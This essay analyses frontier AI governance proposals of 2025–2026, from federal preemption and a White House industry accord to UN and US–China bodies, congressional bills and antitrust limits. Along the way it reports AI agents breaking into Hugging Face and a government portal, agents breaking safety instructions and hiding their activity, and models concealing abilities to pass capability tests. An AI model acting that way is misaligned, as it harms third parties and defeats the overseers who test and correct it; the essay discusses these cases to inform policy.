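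In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision, after objections from state officials in both parties. Supporters tried again in the autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from those states. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and pressure. About a week later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, after negotiating a weaker version that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from the $10 million legislators had approved to $1 million.

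The industry lost 99 to 1 in the Senate, but five months later the president gave it much of what it wanted. Michael Beckel of Issue One, quoted by Raw Story, accuses the White House of "playing favorites" with companies that donate and lobby. He may be right, but Trump also acted because he thought state rules would slow the country down against China.

Congress has since moved away from simply overriding state AI laws. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that none of the three main frontier AI bills would displace stronger state laws.

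### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The closest thing to a federal policy on frontier AI safety is a one-page document that companies and the president signed on 29 September 2026. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories besides Trump as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI.

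The document asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. Internal oversight staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of the board that reviews the internal and external auditors' reports.

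The safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers have no legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing them. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but companies would not be legally required to follow what the committee said.

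The Federal Trade Commission may be one indirect exception, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has punished companies for breaking their own published privacy promises. If a signatory advertised its audits and never held them, the commission could try the same approach. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

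Defenders of the joint commitment make a practical case. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions open. The companies agreed to it quickly and set themselves deadlines within about four months, which is less time than most federal laws take to pass. Trump said that models are so complex that outsiders would find it hard to inspect them, and Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the document a start, and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

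Critics reply that companies under competitive pressure will cut corners unless doing so hurts them more than it helps. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The New York Times supported his case on the day of the signing by revealing that OpenAI had dismissed staff warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Internal controls like those in the first two points work only if managers listen to the staff who run them.

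Companies' record on earlier pledges is mixed. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights from theft. Companies may do more than they disclose, so the true figures could be higher. Even so, pledges seem to change some behaviour and to fail most where compliance is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, as it is with the internal controls in the new document.

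The external auditor is the most promising of the four points because it could give an outsider access to the company's records. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and there is no common standard for passing an audit. Financial audits had similar weaknesses until the energy company Enron collapsed and Congress created a public body in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

Whether the document leads to a law or takes the place of one depends largely on Trump, who opposed federal legislation when he signed the document. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that day that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The first point is a weak argument for waiting, since the technology will keep changing.

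The midterms weakened that position. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. She sponsors one of the bills, so she has an interest in reading the result that way. The morning after the vote, Hashim expected a strong bill to pass Congress in early 2027 and thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most Senate bills require, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

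## Proposals for governments to keep control

If Democrats find the votes for a federal law on frontier AI, they will still have to decide what it should do. A law that gives officials more information about unreleased models will not help if they have no power to stop one, and a government that fears falling behind China may never use that power.

In their 2023 essay, Bremmer and Suleyman proposed international bodies for three problems: governments know too little about AI, they race each other to build it, and they are unprepared for an AI emergency. Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed the designs from climate science, arms control and finance.

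### A scientific panel

The first body would give all governments an assessment of AI's abilities and risks, so that they could rely less on what companies tell them. Bremmer and Suleyman modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research but does not tell governments what to do.

The UN General Assembly established a similar panel on AI in August 2025, and it first met in March 2026. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the panel reports every year, while the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment and needs governments to approve its summaries.

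The panel can also publish short briefs between reports, which get less scientific scrutiny. The first, on 21 September, covered how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. The panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

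The UN scientific panel has no power to demand a company's records, so it cannot tell governments much about models that companies keep to themselves. Its mandate also excludes military AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel is also concerned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on a risk is clear.

Governments also disagree about how large a role the UN should have in AI governance. On 25 November, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft.

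### Arms control between the United States and China

Bremmer and Suleyman's second proposed body addresses the race. They suggested that a third party could police limits agreed by Washington and Beijing, mainly by monitoring chips and data centres. In the previous section's game, an agreement on restraint could hold if inspectors had a better than 43% chance of catching a cheat in time.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why inspectors might be able to track advanced AI chips. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. Inspectors could therefore record most advanced chips as they left the factory, and later send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen ones. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an unreported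 training run, but the inspectors would learn nothing else about its work. They could not test chips that a country had hidden from them.

Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries' AI regulation. Only certified countries could import advanced chips. This would put strong pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States and China, the two that matter most, because American companies design the chips and China is trying to make its own.

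Existing arrangements are much weaker. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the dialogue is meant to help them share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. The channel could be valuable if, for example, an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, as OpenAI's did with an Australian portal, because Washington could quickly explain that it was not an attack.

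Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first described the new agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering "major" operations. The narrower version could allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small strike. Bessent described no inspections or measures to slow either country down, and he said American companies needed to keep their lead.

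### A board for AI emergencies

The third body would respond to crises. Bremmer and Suleyman called it the Geotechnology Stability Board, after the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. The new board would pool expertise, coordinate national responses and deal directly with the largest technology companies. It could also take down an extremely dangerous model posted online, or direct national authorities to do so.

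This last power goes well beyond those of the proposal's financial model, the Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations have no legal force. It would also do little about open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that their proposed board would need "some level of online censorship", which many governments would use for other purposes if they could.

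No such board existed by December 2026. One might have helped that month, when American and British officials knew more than other governments about the weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. It could have told those governments which methods to replace first. But telling more governments would have made a leak more likely, and some of them would have wanted to use the weaknesses themselves.

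### Whether companies should have a seat

Bremmer and Suleyman want AI companies to attend international summits and sign the agreements, with states keeping a final veto. They argue that rules made without the companies will fail because the companies control the technology. Chesterman notes that in the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, for example, states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights.

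A company's signature would do little to fix this, because a government can bind a company through national law without one. Bremmer and Suleyman's own financial model works this way, since regulators consult banks, but banks are not members of the Financial Stability Board.

Companies could also use a seat to weaken the rules. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledge the danger of regulatory capture, but a final government veto is little protection against it. Governments can use the veto to block bad rules they notice, but it doesn't stop a company with better information from persuading officials that a useful rule is impossible. Even the UN panel, which governments tried to insulate from the industry, has four members who work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

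Governments need AI companies' knowledge, but they can get it by requiring companies to give evidence and open their records, while leaving decisions to officials. This seems better than giving companies a seat on the bodies that make those decisions, at least where a government has the legal power to demand the evidence.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. This would address officials' lack of information and clear legal authority.

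| Proposal | Distinctive feature | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Companies may not know what they must do to avoid a block |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | A release rule may miss models that companies use only internally |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

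The FRONTIER Act shows how a bill can change under criticism. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing a 269-page discussion draft, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

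The July bill was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The revised version would no longer override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to wait for government permission before releasing a model, whereas usually the government has to find a reason to stop one. This makes the regulator's staffing very important. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a similar requirement in OpenAI's blueprint, saying it would bind companies only as far as the government's testers could keep up with releases. A regulator that misses its deadlines will either let models through unchecked or delay every company, depending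 on whether the rules allow a model to go on sale once the deadline passes.

A regulator would not need a huge number of testers. If five frontier companies each released ten models a year and each evaluation took 30 days, about four evaluations would be under way at once on average (50 × 30 ÷ 365). With ten people on each, the regulator would need around 40 evaluators, slightly more than the EU's whole unit had in August. The institute suggests that with so few companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

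The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside companies, where they could see much more. They might learn of an unreleased model or a break-in by an agent within days, while OpenAI took up to 83 days to tell Australia. But they could also come to see things as the companies do. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it stations at American nuclear power plants can stay at one site.

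The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit that description well. Courts would enforce this provision, so it would depend less on the regulator's skill or courage. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and it compensates victims after the harm.

The 18-month delay matters most for the bill's limits on the growth of capabilities. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, the limits would start after the acceleration they were meant to control.

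### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period is the most unusual part, because it would restrict research more as research sped up. If a company needs *g* months to build each generation of models and must then wait *w* months, each generation takes longer by a factor of:

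(*g* + *w*) / *g*

A three-month wait would make each generation take 1.25 times as long for a company that needs 12 months, and four times as long for a company whose AI has cut the work to one month. These are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "much stronger".

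David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The charge has some basis, because a $50 million safety assessment would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Compulsory testing before release could also be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who compete with Anthropic and cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

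But the plan would apply to frontier companies, and a company that can pay a billion dollars for a training run can afford an assessment. The plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own research, and the waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company was furthest ahead. The details of a bill would be better evidence of regulatory capture than Amodei's support for it. Sacks would have a much stronger case if the duties reached small companies that pose little risk, or if Anthropic helped choose the evaluators.

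### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so it has a reason to seek an agreement with them. But under American antitrust law, competitors that agree to limit what they produce can face prosecution, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are a poor defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not decide otherwise for themselves. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety would be making a similar argument.

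Jointly asking the government for rules is legally much safer for AI companies than privately agreeing to hold back products, because courts have protected joint lobbying since 1961. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers regard the companies' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement. Their case is weak if the companies only called for a law, but it would be much stronger if the companies also made a private agreement.

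Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. He is right about much of it, because companies can share information about a security flaw without agreeing on when to release a model. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know what the government intends to prosecute, but private plaintiffs could still sue them.

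Companies could also use an antitrust exemption to hide a cartel. Those short of computing power might welcome an excuse to release fewer models and charge more for them. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid most of this problem, because officials would set the length and the companies would have nothing to agree on.

### Fixed dates and capability triggers

Legislators also have to decide when a rule should take effect. They can set a date, as the EU did, or have the rule take effect when tests show that a model can do something dangerous.

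Suppose Congress passes a law in January 2027 about AI models that can break into well-defended networks without human help. Congress expects such models in January 2030, but they arrive in January 2028. If the law's requirements take effect on a fixed date in January 2030, they give the public no protection from these models for 24 months.

Now suppose the duties start when a test finds the capability. Officials test every three months, take one month to confirm a result, and give companies two months to comply. If the capability appears, on average, halfway between tests, the average delay is 1.5 + 1 + 2 = 4.5 months.

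| When the capability arrives | Rule with a fixed date | Rule with a capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Two years early | 24 months without protection | About 4.5 months without protection |
| On time | Protection at once | About 4.5 months without protection |
| Two years late | 24 months of unnecessary duties | About 4.5 months without protection |

The trigger is much better when the forecast is wrong in either direction, and slightly worse when it is right. But this assumes that the test always works. If each test has only a probability *p* of detecting the capability, the average delay in months becomes:

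4.5 + 3(1/*p* − 1)

With a 50% chance of detection, the delay is 7.5 months. On average, the trigger does worse than the fixed date only if *p* is below about 13%. But the formula assumes that the tests are independent. A model that hides its abilities might pass every test for the same reason, and the duties would then never start. The UN Scientific Panel on AI warns that agents are getting better at finding loopholes and hiding their activity.

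A law could therefore use whichever comes first, the test result or the date. This would limit the gap to 24 months in this example. Officials would still need to hire testers in 2027, well before anyone knew whether the testers were needed, and would need access to unreleased models.

Capability triggers are less suitable for rules about training. As Belfield points out, people often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it, or even after its release. By then someone could have stolen it. This is why governments have used computing thresholds, despite their faults, to decide in advance which training runs deserve attention.

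### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra worries that one company could gain power by keeping the best AI for itself or by making it secretly loyal. Keeping several companies at the same level could prevent this, but Cotra thinks it would be hard to arrange and would leave each company less time for safety work. She prefers two other measures, both of which need a third party to verify that companies comply.

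She first proposes that companies be required to offer outsiders any model they use internally. Governments, rivals and researchers could then buy the same models that a company's staff use, and nobody would have to guess what the strongest models could do.

A company could comply in name only by charging a prohibitive price or reserving nearly all its computing capacity for itself, so the law would also have to regulate the terms of sale. The proposal also conflicts with the reason for restricting models. If the law had forced Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview to anyone from the day its staff began using it, criminals could have used it to search for software vulnerabilities before companies had fixed them. Selling only to approved buyers would reduce that danger, but someone would have to choose the buyers.

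The proposal could work alongside a release rule like the one in the MONITOR Act. If a company could not use a model internally until outsiders could buy it, and could not sell it without approval, officials would have to examine the model before the company used it for research. This would cover internal models, which a release rule alone misses, though it could also slow research considerably.

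Second, Cotra proposes that companies train models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for a chief executive, or anyone else, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. A company might keep records that an auditor could inspect and require several people to approve each change to the training. Checking the training is probably easier than checking the finished model, because no test can reliably reveal a hidden loyalty.

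The law is often unclear when someone has to act. Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic looked official and stood for almost a month before a judge suspended it. During those weeks, a model working for a military contractor would have had to decide whether the ban was lawful. And if Anthropic is right that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, a model that obeyed the law perfectly would still carry out such surveillance when the government asked. Cotra's second remedy therefore protects people from the company more than from the state.

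### A publicly led project

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is to move frontier training from separate companies to a public-private partnership run by the United States and its allies. The partnership would train the largest models at a few heavily secured sites. The partners would start with a pilot project, increase their investment as they learned from it, and later add the remaining frontier projects. Companies and countries would join to get access to advanced chips.

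Unlike nationalisation, this proposal would have several governments share control with companies. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. No single chief executive or president would have exclusive access to the best model.

The project would be very expensive. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Four American companies together already spend on that scale in a single year, so rich governments could afford it, but their legislatures would have to approve the money year after year. The plan also depends on computing power continuing to drive progress. If better algorithms let smaller groups catch up, the project would control less of the technology, even if it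 controlled the largest training runs.

The history of the atomic bomb is a reason to doubt that allies could restrain the United States. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed to develop the bomb together and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Congress largely ended the sharing of nuclear information in 1946, and Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. By then the United States had most of the nuclear factories, much as it now has most of the world's AI computing capacity. Allies would be in a stronger position if some of the computing sites were on their territory and they kept copies of the AI models' weights.

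### Who would restrain the government

Most of these proposals shift power from companies to governments. That is dangerous if the head of government is the one seeking control, as in most of the routes to extreme power concentration that nonplus considers likely.

If the MONITOR Act had been in force in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration could have withheld approval for Anthropic's next model while approving OpenAI's. It could have done so by asking for more tests, without calling Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic waited six months for Lin's final ruling on that label, and an AI company could lose its lead during a delay that long, even if it won the case.

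| Proposal | Check on the government | What a president could still do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts publish without government approval | Ignore them |
| US–China arms control | A third party inspects both countries | Misuse permitted AI at home |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Stronger state laws remain in force | Put pressure on the Commerce Department's regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | The same, and courts decide claims for harm | The same |
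| Amodei's plan | Outside testers assess models | Block one company's training and not another's |
| Cotra's remedies | A third party verifies compliance, and outsiders can buy the models | Seek changes to the laws that models obey |
| Allied project | Other governments and companies share control | Override the partners or leave |

In all three bills, the regulator's position is weak because the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will. Congress could instead create a commission whose members serve fixed terms, but that may not protect the regulator either. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specified causes.

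Davidson and colleagues also propose that governments set rules for their own use of advanced AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A president who wanted an AI system to help with a coup would then have to corrupt more than one company's model. This protection would disappear if a single public project replaced the companies, unless the project's partners each ran and audited their own copy.

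The executive already has much of this power, as the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, so rejecting all the bills would not keep it from the president. The export control law behind that order exempts the Commerce Department's actions from the usual court review of agency decisions, though a company can still argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. A law with published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal could therefore restrain the president more than current law does.

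Those protections take time, but a government may need to stop a dangerous model within hours. Congress could let officials act at once but have their order expire after 30 days unless a judge extended it. Even this limit might not prevent abuse, since the restriction on Fable 5 led Anthropic to make concessions in less than 30 days.
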